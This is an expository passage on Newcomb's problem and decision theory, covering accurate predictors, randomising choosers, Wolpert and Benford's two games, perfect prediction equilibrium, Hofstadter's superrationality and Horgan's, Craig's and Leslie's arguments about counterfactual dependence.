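The cooperative responder presents the opposite difficulty, since either prediction would be correct. If the predictor picks one at random, she wins a million half the time and a thousand otherwise. Her action always matches the prediction, and her payoff is the one the short table lists for that action, but the predictor has determined which line of the table applies. So the chooser may not control the payoff even when the prediction is guaranteed to match the action.

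Viger and colleagues regard the game as incoherent because a predictor with a 99 percent success rate cannot exist if enough players are defiers. If defiers are rare, they argue, one-boxing remains the best strategy because it makes the million most likely to be there. Their argument concerns what kind of player to be, whereas a player who has already seen the contents gives no further evidence about them by acting. Neal reports that advocates of both EDT and CDT widely recommend taking both boxes at that point. A player who reliably follows that advice is using the second strategy in the table, so an accurate predictor will have left her box empty.

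The predictor can avoid the missing fixed point by predicting only what the player would do if she saw the million, which every strategy specifies. The defier would take both boxes, so the predictor leaves out the million. She then takes only the empty box and gets nothing. The predictor was right about what she would have done if she had seen the million, even though she in fact one-boxed.

Announcing a prediction has the same effect as showing the box. Suppose an honest and perfect predictor can tell people whether they will hand over $5. Most people would refuse whatever it said, so it can only tell them that they will refuse. It can tell someone that they will pay only if they would pay after hearing so. A scenario in which it has told you that you will pay therefore assumes that you are such a person.

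If the predictor may announce a probability instead, it can sometimes be right about people who want to prove it wrong. Let q be the announced chance that the player one-boxes, and s(q) the chance that she does so after hearing the announcement. If s is continuous, s(q) − q is at least zero at q = 0 and at most zero at q = 1, so it equals zero for some q from 0 to 1, and that q is an accurate announcement. For a player who one-boxes with probability 1 − q, the accurate announcement is one half. If a player one-boxes whenever q is at most one half and two-boxes otherwise, s jumps from 1 to 0 and no announcement is accurate.

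### Working out a hidden prediction

An opaque box prevents the chooser from seeing the prediction, but she might still calculate it. The philosopher Michael Scriven argued in 1965 that a person who wanted to defeat a predictor could do so if she had the predictor's data, laws and powers of calculation. She would repeat the predictor's reasoning and do the opposite of what it predicted. Scriven took this to show that human behaviour is in one respect unpredictable in principle, even if it is determined.

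David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in 1966 that the argument assumes both parties can finish their calculations. How much each must calculate depends on how much the other does. There may be a predictor with enough time for each chooser, and a chooser with enough time for each predictor, but no pair in which both have enough. For example, if each needs at least one step more than the other takes, a predictor taking m steps and a chooser taking n can both finish only if m is at least n + 1 and n is at least m + 1, which is impossible. Newcomb's problem usually gives the predictor the advantage, though a program able to simulate its predictor would have the advantage instead.

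Ordinary second-guessing gives a chooser no such advantage. Viger and colleagues describe a player who convinces herself that she will one-box, infers that Cassandra, the predictor, must have been convinced too, and takes both boxes at the last moment. But this switch is part of how she chooses, so if it has telltale signs, Cassandra can foresee it and leave the opaque box empty.

Self-reference can also defeat the chooser. Gaifman's *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice* (1999) analyses situations in which choosing any option implies that the chooser has violated the norm guiding her choice, and compares them with paradoxes about truth. Hoang constructs a case that seems to fit this description. A predictor who shares the player's data works out what probability the player gives to taking each of two boxes, then puts a prize in a box to which she gives at most a half. If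 she is nearly sure that she will take the first box, the prize is in the second. Hoang proves that, with n boxes, the player must give a probability of at least 1 − 1/n to choosing badly. The predictor needs to know only her expectations about herself, and does not have to predict which box she will take.

### Choosers who toss coins

A coin toss can defeat the predictor without any self-reference. The player acts on the result, so it is part of y, but it need not be part of x. Suppose she one-boxes on heads and two-boxes on tails, and heads has probability h. A predictor who cannot foresee the toss is right with probability at most the larger of h and 1 − h, which is one half for a fair coin. If the payoff is tied to her choice by rule, the toss causes no difficulty, and she gets the million on heads and the thousand on tails.

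Neal finds Nozick's rule against coin-flippers as odd as penalising players whose deliberations involve logarithms, but he also shows the problem with dropping it. Suppose half the players one-box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. A predictor that can tell the groups apart predicts one-boxing for the first and two-boxing for the second. It correctly predicts the choices of 80 percent of one-boxers and 80 percent of two-boxers, which looks like an ordinary Newcomb problem with R = 0.8.

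A player in the first group who has settled on one-boxing with probability 0.8 can infer that her box is full. The prediction is then certainly right if she one-boxes and certainly wrong if she two-boxes. Her choice gives her no evidence about the million, so EDT, like CDT, favours taking both boxes. But if she is going to follow that advice, her probability of one-boxing isn't 0.8, and she can no longer infer that the box is full.

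Neal credits the computer scientist Scott Aaronson with another way to allow for players who randomise, in which the probability that the predictor fills the box equals the player's probability of one-boxing. EDT then recommends one-boxing with probability 1 and CDT recommends it with probability 0, so the theories still disagree.

Some choices that seem random to the chooser are predictable. Neal's example is a player who one-boxes if the digits of her phone number add up to an even number. She probably doesn't know whether the total is even until she does the sum, but a predictor with her number can do it first. Conversely, a player who doesn't flip a coin may still be unpredictable if she is nearly indifferent between the options. According to *Newcomb's problem as an epistemic Rorschach test*, another LessWrong post, a predictor that physically simulates brains could be almost perfect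 when people's preferences are stable and still fail near the threshold where chance tips the decision.

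## What follows if game theory assumes that predictions always match choices?

A player who lets a coin decide is choosing her probability of one-boxing, and the predictor's accuracy is also a probability. In *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, Wolpert and Benford (2010) argue that one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about which probabilities the player controls and which the predictor controls, and so are solving different games. Benford, a physicist, had worked with William Newcomb, who told him he would take only the opaque box because "why fight a God-like being?"

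### Two ways to divide up the probabilities

Let P(a, p) be the joint distribution of the action and the prediction, which gives a probability to each of the four cells in the full table. It can be factored in two ways:

P(a, p) = P(p | a) × P(a)

P(a, p) = P(a | p) × P(p)

Both equations hold for any joint distribution. They describe different games only once we add who sets which factor.

In the first game, the predictor sets P(p | a), which is its accuracy, and the player sets P(a). Wolpert and Benford call the player who reasons this way Fearful. If she one-boxes with probability q and the predictor has accuracy R, her expected winnings are

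q × 1,000,000R + (1 − q) × (1,001,000 − 1,000,000R)

She can vary only q, the probability that she one-boxes. Raising q increases the total whenever R is above 0.5005, so she sets q = 1 and one-boxes. When R = 1, the total is 1,000,000q + 1,000(1 − q), a weighted average of the payoffs in the two rows of the short table.

In the second game, the predictor sets P(p) and the player, whom they call Realist, sets P(a | p). Since she can't see the prediction, she has to one-box with the same probability q whatever it is, which makes the action and the prediction statistically independent. If the predictor expects one-boxing with probability k, her expected winnings are

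1,000,000k + 1,000(1 − q)

She has no influence on k, so she sets q = 0 and two-boxes.

Each game has a definite answer. Wolpert and Benford think the problem looks paradoxical because people try to play both games at once, which they prove is impossible. Suppose R is 0.9 and the player wants to one-box half the time regardless of the prediction. In 100 games, she one-boxes 50 times, and the predictor expects this in 45 of them. She two-boxes the other 50 times, and the predictor wrongly expects one-boxing in 5 of them. She therefore one-boxes in 45 of the 50 games where the predictor expects it, but in only 5 of the 50 where it expects two-boxing, so her choice is not independent of the prediction. For any R above one half, independence is possible only if q is 0 or 1. Even then, if the predictor is perfect, her choice of q fixes P(p), which Realist had left to the predictor.

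A later version, *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* (2018), checks three ways of merging the games. Some of the player's and predictor's combined choices violate the laws of probability if both keep every power they have in either game, or if the player has Realist's powers and the predictor has the ones Fearful attributes to it. If the player sets only P(a) and the predictor only P(p), the result is Realist's game again. Wolpert and Benford recommend neither game, and conclude that Newcomb's question is badly posed until the game is specified.

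### Accuracy, payoffs and time

Wolpert and Benford call the assumption of perfect prediction a red herring, because the two games conflict at any accuracy above one half. The later version adds that the payoffs are irrelevant too, since they never appear in the proof. Both claims are right about whether the games are incompatible, but whether Fearful and Realist disagree about what to do depends on accuracy and payoffs together. At R = 0.5002 the games are incompatible, but Fearful and Realist both take two boxes, because R is below the threshold of 0.5005.

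The proof doesn't mention time either. It would work equally well if the "prediction" came after the choice, or if the predictor watched the player choose. Fearful would then worry that the predictor can see what she does. Realist's independence assumption would require her to believe that she can hide her choice so well that the predictor can only guess.

Fearful's game is close to a rule-based one. Wolpert and Benford remark that conventional game theory could represent Fearful's reasoning only as a two-stage game in which the player moves first and the predictor responds to what it has observed, which reverses the order in Newcomb's story. With R = 1, Fearful's formulas are the same as those for Bostrom's predictor who waits for the player's choice. They don't represent the fact that the box was already full or empty when the player chose.

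### Does the two-games diagnosis survive?

Neal replied in 2026 that the second game discards the defining feature of Newcomb's problem, the predictor's skill. If the prediction is independent of the choice, the predictor is only guessing. A two-boxer can instead grant that the predictor is right nine times in ten and still take both boxes. That skill requires only a statistical dependence between prediction and choice, which CDT leaves out of its calculation by using unconditional probabilities. Neal quotes a 1981 passage in which Lewis called the use of unconditional probabilities essential.

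A small model supports Neal. Suppose 500 players are inclined to one-box and 500 to two-box, the predictor reads these inclinations perfectly, and 90% of each group follow them. In total, 500 people one-box, and the predictor expected 450 of them to do so. The same numbers hold for two-boxing, so R is 0.9 for both actions. One-boxers win $900,000 on average and two-boxers $101,000. Yet 500 of the 1,000 opaque boxes are full whatever anyone does. Forcing all the players to one-box after the predictor had finished would have given them an average of $500,000, while forcing them all to two-box would have given them $501,000.

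This is one consistent game with one joint distribution, in which the predictor is skilled and the choice has no causal influence on the prediction. Wolpert and Benford are right that two variables allow only two factorisations, but the players' inclinations are a third variable. Evidential and causal decision theory still disagree about this game even though it is fully specified, so an ambiguous specification can't be the whole source of the paradox.

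Part of Wolpert and Benford's diagnosis is still right. A player who imagines choosing differently has to decide whether to hold P(p | a) or P(p) fixed, and Newcomb's problem doesn't specify which. Evidential theorists hold the first fixed and causal theorists the second, so the two factorisations restate the old dispute compactly. Wolpert and Benford count it as an advantage that they need no concept of causality or free will. But they rely on those concepts when they stipulate who "sets" each factor, and this stipulation decides between one-boxing and two-boxing.

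### An outcome that foresight would undo

Newcomb's predictor has no stake in the outcome, but in most of game theory the one who anticipates a choice is another player with their own payoffs. The choice of what to hold fixed then affects how both should play. In *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium*, Ghislain Fourny, Stéphane Reiche and Jean-Pierre Dupuy illustrate this with a game between Peter and Mary. Peter moves first and can either end the game or trust Mary. If he trusts her, she can reciprocate or exploit him.

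| Course of play | Peter gets | Mary gets |
|---|---|---|
| **Peter stops** | 0 | 0 |
| **Peter trusts, Mary reciprocates** | 1 | 1 |
| **Peter trusts, Mary exploits** | −1 | 2 |

The usual solution is the subgame perfect equilibrium, which game theorists find by backward induction, starting from the last move. Once Peter has trusted her, Mary can get 2 by exploiting him or 1 by reciprocating, so she exploits him. Peter expects this, so he stops and gets 0 rather than trusting her and getting −1. Mary also gets 0, though both would have preferred 1 each. Mary reasons as a two-boxer does, because she treats Peter's trust as a past event that her choice can't change.

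Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy drop the assumption that Peter's move would have been the same whatever Mary did. In their theory, if she had acted differently, he would have foreseen it and acted accordingly. This dependence is counterfactual rather than causal, so they don't claim that she influences the past. They think people often confuse the two kinds of dependence.

The solution must then be an outcome that still happens when both players foresee it, which makes it a fixed point. The theory finds it with two principles. The first eliminates an outcome if a player who foresaw it could guarantee herself something better by leaving the path that leads to it. The second applies when everything that could still follow one move is better for the player than everything that could follow her other moves. She then makes that move. In Peter and Mary's game the reasoning goes as follows:

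1. Suppose both foresee that Mary will exploit Peter. He would get −1, so he stops and gets 0. Mary never gets to move, and the exploitation they foresaw doesn't happen. The first principle eliminates this outcome.
2. If Peter trusts Mary, the only remaining outcome gives him 1. If he stops, he gets 0. By the second principle he trusts her.
3. Mary can't exploit him, because step 1 eliminated that outcome, so she reciprocates. Both get 1.

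The argument isn't circular, although it uses Peter's option of stopping to rule out exploitation and then rules out stopping as well. The first step shows only that Peter would stop if he foresaw exploitation, not that he does stop.

When Mary chooses, she already knows that Peter has trusted her, much like a player who has looked into the opaque box and seen the million. Her choice gives her no new information about Peter's move, so EDT, like CDT, recommends exploiting him. The new theory goes further than one-boxing with a closed box, because it still recommends that she reciprocate, on the grounds that Peter would have stopped if she had been going to exploit him.

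In a longer game, a referee puts dollars on a table one at a time, and two players take turns choosing to take the pot, which ends the game, or leave it to grow. By backward induction, the first player takes the first dollar. According to the new theory, the second player can't take the pot on her first turn, because the first player would have foreseen it and taken the pot himself, so he can safely leave it. The same reasoning applies at every later stage, so the pot reaches its full size.

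Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy prove that exactly one such equilibrium exists in every finite game in which players know all earlier moves, nothing is left to chance and nobody is indifferent between two outcomes. It is also Pareto-optimal, meaning no other outcome makes one player better off without making another worse off. However, a player can still do worse in it than in the subgame perfect equilibrium of the same game.

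They also claim that their theory avoids a well-known puzzle about backward induction. To conclude that Peter stops, backward induction assumes that Mary would act rationally after he trusted her. But by the same reasoning, a rational Peter never trusts her, so if she ever has to move, one of the assumptions about rationality has already failed. The new theory assumes rationality only along the path the players actually follow.

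### Simultaneous choices and the diagonal

People can also predict a choice that someone else is making at the same time in another room. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter considered such cases in a 1983 *Scientific American* column on what he called superrationality. He argued that if reasoning alone dictates an answer, all ideal reasoners in the same situation must reach it. They will therefore all make the same choice in a symmetrical game, where every player has the same options and payoffs.

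In the prisoner's dilemma, which Lewis had treated as a pair of Newcomb problems, this rules out two of the four outcomes. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting brings a player one more unit whatever the other does. But if both players must act alike, the only possible outcomes are mutual cooperation, which gives each player 2, and mutual defection, which gives each player 1, so superrational players cooperate. Newcomb's table is shortened in the same way, by removing the outcomes in which the prediction and the choice differ.

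Hofstadter's argument needs symmetry. In *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, Fourny uses repeated elimination instead. Each prisoner can guarantee himself at least 1 by defecting, so he would not cooperate if he foresaw a payoff of 0. This eliminates the two outcomes in which only one prisoner defects. With those outcomes gone, cooperating guarantees 2, which is more than mutual defection pays. Mutual defection is therefore eliminated too, leaving mutual cooperation. Fourny calls the surviving outcome, when there is one, the Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium.

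The method can recommend giving up a dominant action in games without symmetry too. In one of Fourny's examples, the row player has an action that pays him more than his alternatives whatever the column player does. The standard solution, the Nash equilibrium, in which no player would gain by changing only his own action, pays 5 to one player and 6 to the other. The outcome that survives elimination pays them 6 and 8, but the row player must give up his dominant action to reach it.

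Sometimes no outcome survives Fourny's method. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. If both go straight they get 0 each, and if both swerve they get 2 each. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 3. Under Hofstadter's method, both should swerve, because 2 is more than 0. Under Fourny's method, swerving guarantees at least 1, which eliminates the crash. But then going straight guarantees 3, and no remaining outcome gives both drivers 3, so the second round eliminates every remaining outcome. If both foresaw that they would swerve, each would have a reason to go straight.

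If a rule instead linked the steering wheels so that both cars had to do the same thing, only the outcomes on the diagonal would be possible, and both drivers would swerve. Fourny's drivers must predict each other correctly while remaining free to respond to the prediction, and no outcome of this game meets both conditions. Assuming that predictions always match choices can therefore be inconsistent with the players' rationality, even in a game where a rule enforcing matching actions would create no inconsistency.

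### Where the correlation comes from

Fourny treats this reasoning as a third decision theory, alongside CDT and EDT. It keeps Gibbard and Harper's formula for CDT but drops their assumption that the prediction would have been the same whichever choice the agent made. The probability that the million would be there is then 1 for one-boxing and 0 for two-boxing, so one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000. The CDT formula therefore recommends two-boxing only with a further assumption about what the prediction would have been.

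An obvious objection is that the theory assumes the correlation its players profit from. The payoffs in Peter and Mary's game don't connect his move to hers. If Mary exploited Peter after he had trusted her, she would get 2, and the rules would let her keep it. Likewise, a player who defects against a cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma gets 3.

Fourny, like Hofstadter, answers that the connection comes from players applying the same logic to the same assumptions, which requires no telepathy or causal influence. Fourny also cites Dupuy's argument that physics already separates causal from counterfactual dependence, since measurements on two entangled particles can be connected although neither affects the other. Entanglement shows that such a connection is possible, but the evidence for it comes from experiments on particles and gives no reason to think that Peter and Mary are connected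 in the same way.

*Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* argues that the players don't need to be perfect predictors, only to believe that they are. If both believe it, they calculate the same unique outcome and act on it, which makes their prediction come true. People who reject the theory can still use it to find an outcome they would all accept, and then sign a contract to bring it about.

This explains how such players could cooperate, but it doesn't give Mary a reason to believe that Peter would have stopped if she had been going to exploit him. Their cooperation depends on that belief. As long as she reciprocates, nothing tests it, and it could be false without either of them finding out. Peter doesn't need the new theory, because an ordinary game theorist who knew that Mary would reciprocate would also trust her, since a payoff of 1 is better than 0.

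A contract changes this by adding a rule, such as a fine of 2 if Mary exploits Peter. She then gets 0 for exploiting him and 1 for reciprocating, so backward induction now leads to trust and reciprocation too. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced a related arrangement called "program equilibrium", in which players submit computer programs that can read one another. A program can cooperate with an exact copy of itself and punish anything else, so a player who submits a different program does worse. But Fourny points out that this arrangement does not ensure that if one player had submitted a different program, the other would have done so too.

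## Does a predictor that is certain to be right make the payoff depend logically on the choice?

Fourny assumes that if the choice had been different, the prediction would have been different too. Horgan tried to justify that assumption, starting from the chooser's confidence in the predictor. He granted that the contents of the opaque box don't depend causally on what she does. But he thought another kind of dependence mattered at least as much, and took precedence in the limit case, where she is completely certain that the prediction is correct. He argued that in this case the contents depend logically on her act.

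### Horgan's argument step by step

Craig (1987), in *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox*, sets out the argument and follows the debate about it. For the limit case it goes like this:

1. I am certain that the prediction matches my choice. (This is stipulated.)
2. My certainty doesn't rest on any belief about which choice I will make. (This also belongs to the set-up.)
3. If I am certain in this way that something won't happen, I should ignore it when deciding. (This is an assumption about rational choice.)
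4. So when I ask what would happen if I took both boxes, I should imagine that the predictor expected it, and likewise for taking one. (This follows from the first three steps.)
5. If I took both boxes I would get $1,000, and if I took one I would get $1,000,000. (This follows from step 4 and the rule for filling the box.)
6. I should do what would bring me more, so I should take one box. (Causal theorists share the principle but not the conclusion.)

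Step 3 can't apply to every possibility the chooser is certain won't happen. Once she has decided to one-box, she may be certain that she won't two-box, and if she ignored two-boxing too, she would have nothing to compare with one-boxing. Step 2 avoids this problem because, before she has any view about what she will do, she is already certain that the prediction matches her choice.

The payoff depends logically on the choice only in a limited sense. If the chooser takes one box, the prediction is correct, and the predictor follows the rule for filling the box, then the million must be there. Her one-boxing alone doesn't entail this. The entailment also works in reverse, since under the same rule a full box and a correct prediction entail that she one-boxes. Her certainty that the predictor is right lets her infer the box's contents from her choice, but it doesn't make the prediction's correctness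 a truth of logic.

The step from inference to advice depends on how we read counterfactuals, statements about what would have happened. On David Lewis's account, "if A had happened, B would have happened" is true if B happens in the possible world most like ours in which A happens. His standard way of judging likeness keeps the past the same as far as possible. A backtracking counterfactual changes the past to fit A. *Two-boxing is irrational* takes an example from the philosopher Kent Bach. A man who insists on eight hours' sleep went to bed at midnight and got up at eight. If he had got up at six, he would have gone to bed at ten. Horgan thinks Newcomb's problem calls for the backtracking reading, on which the nearest world where Ann takes both boxes has an accurate predictor and a slightly different past.

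The argument also applies to Joe, who fears that a taste for academic work is a sign that he has inherited his father's disease. In Nozick's version, as Craig reports it, an academic career is worth 100 to Joe if he is healthy and −20 if he is ill, while an athletic career is worth 95 if he is healthy and −25 if he is ill. Suppose Joe is certain that he will become an academic if and only if he has the disease. By Horgan's steps, he should compare −20 with 95 and become an athlete, although an academic career is 5 better whether or not he has the disease. Anyone who agrees with Nozick that this is a wild way to choose a career has to reject step 3 or explain why it holds for a prediction but not for an inherited disease.

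### Levi's and Eells's objections

Levi objected that Horgan had confused the chance of an action given the prediction with the chance of the prediction given the action. Horgan replied that he took the problem to include a further stipulation, that almost all past one-boxers had found the million and almost all past two-boxers had got only the thousand. Craig thinks this stipulation was already in Nozick's text, where every previous one-boxer got the million.

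Levi's objection disappears when the predictor is certain to be right. If the probability of a mismatch between prediction and choice is zero, it is also zero given either action, as long as the chooser gives both actions some probability. Very high overall accuracy doesn't guarantee high accuracy given each action, because a predictor that always predicts two-boxing can be very accurate overall when two-boxing is very likely.

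The philosopher Ellery Eells thought the argument was circular. He took step 2 to say that the chooser is certain the prediction would match whichever action she took, which only someone who already accepts backtracking would grant. Horgan replied that he meant something weaker, that the chooser's evidence that the predictor is right includes nothing about how likely she is to choose either way. This claim can be stated without a counterfactual. His reply answers Eells's objection to step 2, but step 3 still needs a defence.

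Eells proposed a rule for two-boxers that, in the nearest world where a player acts differently, every difference from the actual world must be caused by her act. Under this rule, one-boxing would make sense only if causation ran backwards. Craig replied that the rule simply assumes that causal dependence is the only kind that matters.

Horgan eventually called the dispute a "hopeless stalemate". A two-boxer can insist that she would get $1,000 more by taking both boxes, whatever the opaque box holds. If asked why she reads the counterfactuals that way, she can refuse to give any reason that doesn't involve counterfactuals. Craig thinks Horgan conceded too much, because the dispute is about how to read the counterfactuals. He points to Horgan's own variant in which two-boxing leads to the player's death. But a causal theorist can reply that the prediction settled the death before she chose,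 just as it settled the million.

### A predictor that is never wrong and one that cannot be

Craig distinguishes an inerrant predictor, which makes no mistakes in the actual world, from an essentially infallible one, which makes none in any possible world. A chooser can be equally certain that either has predicted correctly.

Suppose the predictor is only inerrant, and Ann takes one box as it expected. She can still say, "Had I taken both, the prediction would have been false." Her claim is consistent with the prediction being true and with her having been certain that it was. According to *Two-boxing is irrational*, Gibbard and Harper, in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1981), call a predictor infallible if it is in fact always right. Even with such a predictor, on their reading, "if I were to two-box, the predictor would have expected it" is false when the speaker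 is going to one-box.

This also gives causal theorists an answer to the suggestion that certainty removes the two mismatched cells from the payoff table. *Decisions in dynamic settings* (1986) interprets the table in a way that keeps those cells. The cell for the actual choice and the matching prediction gives what the chooser is certain she will receive. The other cell for the same prediction gives what she is certain she would have received if she had chosen differently. So $1,001,000 can belong in the table even if she is sure nobody will ever collect it.

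An essentially infallible predictor makes this harder to maintain. Ann's past now includes such a predictor expecting her to take one box, and no possible world combines that past with her taking both. The nearest world in which she takes both must therefore have a different past. Craig concludes that one-boxing follows even from Lewis's standard way of judging how similar worlds are, without Horgan's special one. Gibbard and Harper's version of CDT would then recommend one-boxing, as it does under Fourny's assumption.

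Craig's conclusion also depends on a premise about which possible worlds are most like the actual one. This predictor cannot be wrong, but it is possible for Ann to take both boxes and find a million that some fallible being put there. That world differs from the actual one in who filled the box, but the box's contents are the same. Craig must assume that it is less like the actual world than a world in which the infallible predictor left the box empty, and that assumption isn't obviously true.

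Craig's predictor is God, who knows what people will do. The philosopher J. L. Mackie and others objected that this would require backward causation. Craig answers that the dependence isn't causal. In his view, the statement "Ann will take one box" was true yesterday because of what she does today, but her act didn't cause it to be true. God knows every truth, so God's belief depends on her act in the same non-causal way.

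If Craig is right, versions of CDT that agree about the ordinary problem may disagree here. A version based only on what would happen if she acted differently can recommend one-boxing. A version that holds fixed everything outside her causal influence requires evaluating two-boxing with the million in the box, which the description of the predictor rules out. Its defenders must either assign a payoff to an impossible combination or deny that she has both options. Pruss (2010), in *Is there a cost to two-boxing in Newcomb cases?*, similarly distinguishes cases in which the prediction might have been different had the choice been different from cases in which it would not. He suspects that causal theorists shouldn't accept that losing out in Newcomb cases is a significant drawback of their theory.

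Nozick imagined a friend who can see into the opaque box through a transparent side and hopes the player will take both boxes. The philosopher George Schlesinger argued that one-boxing therefore means acting against the advice of a fully informed well-wisher. Craig replies that a friend who saw the million and understood the predictor would know the player was going to take one box, and would simply be glad. That is a good reply if the predictor cannot err. If it could err but never does, the friend still knows just as surely what the player will do, but a causal theorist can say the friend is right to wish she would take the extra thousand.

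In Nozick's statement of the problem in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969), the player's evidence leads her to believe that the prediction is "almost certainly" correct. Craig also quotes him on a predictor who sees into the future and is no more likely to be wrong than a bystander watching the player choose. Nozick says that in that case there is no problem and she should take only the opaque box. But bystanders sometimes misperceive what they see, so his exception depends on how the predictor gets its information rather than on perfect accuracy.

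### Choosing a thousand dollars with full knowledge

If the predictor is certain to be right, a two-boxer knows that she will leave with $1,000. According to Lewis's *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), one-boxers follow the indicative conditional that if they take one box, they will be millionaires, while two-boxers follow the counterfactual conditional that if they took only one box, they would be a thousand dollars poorer than they will be after taking both.

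*Two-boxing is irrational* questions whether the counterfactual can justify an action by itself. Its example is a negotiator who wants only to do better than his rival would have done in his place. He believes that his rival would have made $1 million, so his counterfactual aim becomes the ordinary aim of making more than that, and he has reason to reject an easy $900,000. Similarly, someone who has decided to two-box believes that the opaque box is empty, so her aim of getting more than she would by one-boxing becomes the aim of getting more than nothing. But she can't deny that she will also get more than nothing if she one-boxes, since all her evidence indicates that one-boxers get $1 million.

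The argument assumes that a counterfactual aim justifies an action only if that aim leads to another that can be stated without counterfactuals. A two-boxer can reject this assumption. She can hold that the fact that taking the clear box would add $1,000 is already a reason to take it, and asking her to restate that reason in terms of what she will get comes close to asking her to accept the evidential theory.

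Causal theorists say that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrational people. Lewis considered whether a predictor could instead reward people for choosing irrationally by the evidential theorist's standards. Suppose a perfectly accurate predictor leaves the million exactly when it expects the action that evidential decision theory rejects.

- If EDT rejects two-boxing, then two-boxing is worth $1,001,000 and one-boxing nothing, so EDT recommends two-boxing.
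- If EDT rejects one-boxing, then one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000, so EDT recommends one-boxing.
- If EDT rejects neither, the million is never there. Two-boxing is then better by $1,000, so EDT rejects one-boxing.

Each case contradicts itself, so the chooser can't both face such a predictor and believe its announced policy. Lewis had hoped to show that everyone must agree a good predictor can make irrational people rich. Instead he concluded, with regret, that evidential decision theorists can consistently deny it, and he called the result a standoff.

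### From 0.999999 to 1

Neither theory supports the common view that a player should take one box if she knows the predictor never errs, but both if there is the slightest chance of a mistake. The table shows the value of each action for a player who thinks she is equally likely to take one box or both.

| | R = 0.999999 | R = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **EDT: one-boxing** | $999,999 | $1,000,000 |
| **EDT: two-boxing** | $1,001 | $1,000 |
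| **CDT: one-boxing** | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| **CDT: two-boxing** | $501,000 | $501,000 |

For an evidential theorist, certainty increases the advantage of one-boxing by $2, from $998,998 to $999,000. For a causal theorist, it changes nothing. A player who two-boxes at the lower accuracy and one-boxes at the higher one expects $1,001 from the first predictor and $1,000,000 from the second. By her own estimates, it would be worth paying up to $998,999 to swap the first for the second, even though the swap removes only one error in a million games. A player who took one box from the first predictor could expect $999,999 without paying anything.

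Arif Ahmed argues in *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* (2015) that it is irrational to treat an infallible predictor as a special case, and that the temptation to do so comes from a well-documented cognitive illusion. By infallible he means certainly correct in the actual world, which is Craig's weaker sense. The illusion he has in mind seems to be the certainty effect, the tendency to give the last step to certainty more weight than an equal increase in probability elsewhere, since he cites a 2008 study by Sharoni Shafir and colleagues on how certainty affects risk-taking. He also cites Teddy Seidenfeld's *Comments on causal decision theory* (1984) and Jordan Howard Sobel's *Infallible predictors* (1988).

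Ahmed's conclusion doesn't settle whether to take one box or both. One-boxers can start with a predictor that is certain to be right, where taking one box seems obvious to many people, and argue that a one-in-a-million chance of error can't change the answer. Two-boxers can start with a much less accurate predictor. Leslie reports that Nozick presumed everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60 percent of the time. If they would do so because the choice doesn't affect the prediction, the same reason applies at 99 percent and at 100. Leslie says he would take one box even at 60 percent, where EDT values one-boxing at $600,000 and two-boxing at $401,000.

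Continuity does allow some changes of advice. Under EDT, the advantage of one-boxing is 2,000,000R − 1,001,000 dollars, which rises steadily with R and passes through zero at R = 0.5005. The advice changes at that accuracy, where the two actions are worth the same. For a player who switches to one-boxing only at R = 1, the advantage of one-boxing is −$1,000 at every lower accuracy and then jumps to $999,000. Continuity is compatible with both theories, but it rules out that jump and therefore the compromise of one-boxing only when the predictor is perfect.

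A causal theorist can still have a good reason to change her answer if she learns that the predictor cannot err, and not just that it never does. If she accepts Craig's claim about essentially infallible predictors, the threshold from Bostrom's case applies, and she should take one box if her probability of facing such a predictor exceeds one in a thousand. If she is instead certain that the predictor is right but could have been wrong, she should take both boxes.

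### Ensuring something without causing it

Leslie, in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, tried to describe a kind of control that doesn't depend on causation. He imagines a universe with two mirror-image halves, in which his double does whatever he does. By throwing a stone at a bird, he can make certain that his double throws one too, though he doesn't cause the second throw. Leslie calls this "quasi-causing" the throw. He means more than having evidence that the double will throw, because he thinks it is also true that if he were to throw a stone, the double would. The double quasi-causes his throw as well.

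In Leslie's version of Newcomb's problem, Professor Laplace has a computer model of Leslie that runs faster than Leslie himself does. If Leslie takes both boxes, he quasi-causes the model to have taken both already. The model's choice then causes Laplace, in the ordinary way, to leave the opaque box empty. Leslie concludes that he should take only the opaque box.

He doesn't need the model to be perfect. If voltage irregularities made it wrong 8 percent of the time, he would still take one box, and he sees no important difference if the errors come from a crude model instead. How much reliability he needs depends on the prizes. In a version where the players win minutes of freedom, and the selfish choice adds one minute to a possible million, Lewis's formula gives a reliability threshold of 0.5000005.

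Leslie limits what an action can quasi-cause. Suppose the genes that incline people to smoke also give them a disease. One twin's smoking may quasi-cause the other to smoke, because their behaviour has the same basis. But it doesn't quasi-cause the other twin to have those genes or develop the disease. Leslie can therefore take one box without telling Joe to become an athlete, which Horgan's argument did not allow. On Leslie's view, certainty isn't necessary for this kind of control, because a model that is right 92 percent of the time is good enough. It isn't sufficient either, because a perfect correlation between one's action and one's father's disease gives one no control over the disease.

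Leslie's case for one-boxing runs into trouble when a predictor that is certain to be right doesn't use a replica. Suppose it tests players for a gene that makes people take one box. The player's choice doesn't quasi-cause her gene, and it is hard to see how it could quasi-cause the result of a test for that gene. Leslie's argument would then fail even if the test were never wrong, although a player who knew only the test's record couldn't tell it from Professor Laplace's computer.

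Lewis had used replicas before Leslie did and drew the opposite conclusion, that it is rational to take the thousand however reliable the replica is. His account of counterfactuals explains why, since the nearest world in which Leslie chooses differently has the same past, including the model's finished run. So on Lewis's standard reading it isn't true that the model would have chosen differently, and Leslie has only named the backtracking that Lewis rejects.

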